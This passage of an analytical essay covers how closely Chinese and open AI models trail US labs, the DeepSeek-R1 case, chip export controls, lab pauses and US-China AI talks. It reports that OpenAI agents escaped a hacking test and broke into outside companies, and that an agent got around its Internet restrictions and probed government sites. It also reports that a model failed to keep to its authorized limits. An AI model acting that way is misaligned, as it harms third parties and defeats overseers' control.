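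The ECI may also overstate the capabilities of open models. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private tests, and concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Adjusting Epoch AI's four-month estimate by that factor gives nearly eight months, which matches CAISI's estimate. One Useful Thing puts the usual lag at six to twelve months and adds that open models don't always perform as well as their benchmark scores suggest.

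AISI's figure covers only hacking, and AISI warns that its results can't be extended to other abilities. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it only matched Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. The simulated networks have no defenders. The results also don't predict how soon open models will match the large jumps in hacking ability that AISI saw in Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

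None of these estimates measures the ability to find a new technique. If American laboratories stalled, Chinese ones could keep improving for several months by following them, but would then have to find the technique that starts the next S-curve themselves. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a US congressional commission on China, gives some evidence that they could. It credits Chinese laboratories with architectural and training advances that are now industry standards.

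### DeepSeek-R1 and the four-month copy

OpenAI previewed o1 on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek previewed a reasoning model ten weeks later and released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning and its training method. But it announced that the method used reinforcement learning and that longer answers gave better results, so DeepSeek knew that the idea worked and roughly what approach to try.

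Matching o1's performance took longer than copying the technique. R1 scored 139.3 on the ECI, while Epoch AI gives o1-mini 136.6 and the full o1, from December 2024, 142.7. An update to R1 in May 2025 came within about a point of o1, and a Qwen model from Alibaba clearly passed it in July. The technique therefore crossed the border in four months, and the full capability in five to seven. For comparison, open models needed more than a year to match GPT-4, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*

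Commercial use took longer still. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow. "Nobody" is surely an exaggeration, but a model can match its rival on tests long before it competes for the same customers.

R1 is an unusually favourable case for imitation, because reinforcement learning was still cheap enough that DeepSeek didn't have to match the spending of American laboratories. A technique that works only with an enormous training run would be much harder to copy in four months.

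### Do export controls delay a rival or redirect it?

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Under American pressure, the Netherlands has also kept ASML from selling extreme-ultraviolet machines to China. These controls could slow China's progress along the current S-curve, make it rebuild technology it can't buy, or push it towards a different technology.

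The controls do cause delay. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC made a 7-nanometre-class processor for Huawei by 2023, but TSMC had sold chips of that class since 2018. SMIC also had to use older lithography machines and print some layers several times, which raises costs and causes more defects.

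The delay in AI models is smaller than expected from the shortage of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Kimi K2.5 and that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, about 11 times as much. At the rate Suleyman cites, better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given level of performance every eight months, so a developer with an eleventh of the computation should reach that level about 28 months later. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored only two points lower. Epoch AI marks the GPT-5 estimate as speculative, but even if it is three times too high, the expected lag is still 15 months.

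Chinese developers therefore seem to get much more from each unit of computation than that rate implies. One possible reason is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations". Chip controls don't stop distillation, because the answers travel over the Internet.

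Developers have also adapted to the chips they could get. DeepSeek trained V3, the base model for R1, on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a version for China with slower connections between chips. Its engineers set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to handle communication between chips, and did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. These methods helped DeepSeek move along the existing S-curve at lower cost, without starting a new one. American laboratories want cheaper training too, so the controls probably sped up this kind of work more than they caused it.

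There is better evidence that export controls lead to duplicated work. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet machine, which could produce the light but had not yet made working chips. If the team succeeds, China will have spent years and a great deal of money on something ASML already sells, though the world will have a second supplier.

Current evidence suggests that export controls slow the trailing country's progress along the current S-curve and make it repeat work. They may still push it onto a different curve, since a country that can't win by using more computation has more reason to bet on a technique that needs less. So far, no Chinese technique is a clear example of this.

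### Slowing down on purpose

Developers could also try to space the curves further apart. A single pause would delay the field by at most the length of the pause, like the late curve in the tenfold chain, and by less if developers kept collecting chips and ideas during it. They would have to pause before every new technique to lower the long-run growth rate. In the tenfold chain, pausing for six months each time would increase the spacing from two years to two and a half and cut the growth rate by 20%.

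In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a hacking test and broke into outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). They asked Washington to back an international effort to build the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They wanted the ability to slow down but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI endorsed the statement as a company, writing that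 AI might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

Amodei went further on 12 September in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators in laboratories, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, which needed no one else's agreement. Altman promised to match that commitment, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*.

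Meanwhile the laboratories paused some of their own work. In August OpenAI stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until the 28th, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In September OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its Internet access, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

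OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so customers waited only about a month longer for a new model.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. None of these measures limits the speed of development. The Associated Press describes the accord as self-policing in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

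### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

At a summit in September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). "Superintelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides had agreed to set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, and that he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

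The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterwards the leaders had agreed AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also mentions an agreement on "minimum guardrails", but doesn't explain what they are.

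These agreements could reduce accidents and misunderstandings, but none of the reported terms would slow development. On the day of the meeting, Trump told other Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. The United States had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the summit.

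Four days earlier, the United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea and Britain, had signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains. The Netherlands, where the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet machines is based, did not sign it.

### Can restraint survive rivalry?

The pessimistic argument is that each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. The table gives invented payoffs for one of two countries, where c is the loss that country expects from an AI accident, which hurts both countries if either one races.

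| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This country slows down | 3 | 1 − c |
| This country races | 4 − c | 2 − c |

If c is zero, racing scores one point more in either column, so both countries race even though both would prefer to slow down together, which is the prisoner's dilemma. If c is greater than 1, slowing down is better if the rival also slows down, because 3 is more than 4 − c. But racing is still better if the rival races. A frightening accident can therefore make an agreement possible but doesn't guarantee one, since each side also has to trust or check the other. A training run is hard to observe from abroad, though governments could count chips and inspect large data centres.

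Events in the autumn of 2026 mostly fit the pessimistic view. The leading laboratories kept releasing flagship models in November, and METR found that Anthropic's progress had sped up. The Straits Times reports that Trump had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Amodei himself has warned that authoritarian governments could build more powerful models than the United States, which is an argument for slowing down only if China does too.

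But laboratories did pause, without a treaty and without waiting for their rivals. No leading laboratory had paused after the best-known earlier appeal, an open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month halt to training models more powerful than GPT-4. The August 2026 pause did OpenAI little competitive harm, since it took first place on the ECI in September. The pauses were also in the companies' own interest, because a firm whose agents break into other companies risks lawsuits and regulation.

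The pauses were too short to show up in the public data. At 14 points a year, two weeks of progress is about half a point on the ECI, and Epoch AI's margin of error for a single model is several points.

If one laboratory stops alone, it delays the frontier only until another passes it, which has typically taken about seven weeks. If every American laboratory stopped, Chinese ones might need seven months or more to catch up. They might also slow down, because they would have fewer new techniques and model outputs to copy. A six-month national pause would use up most of the American lead, as estimated by Epoch AI. No government has yet proposed such a pause.
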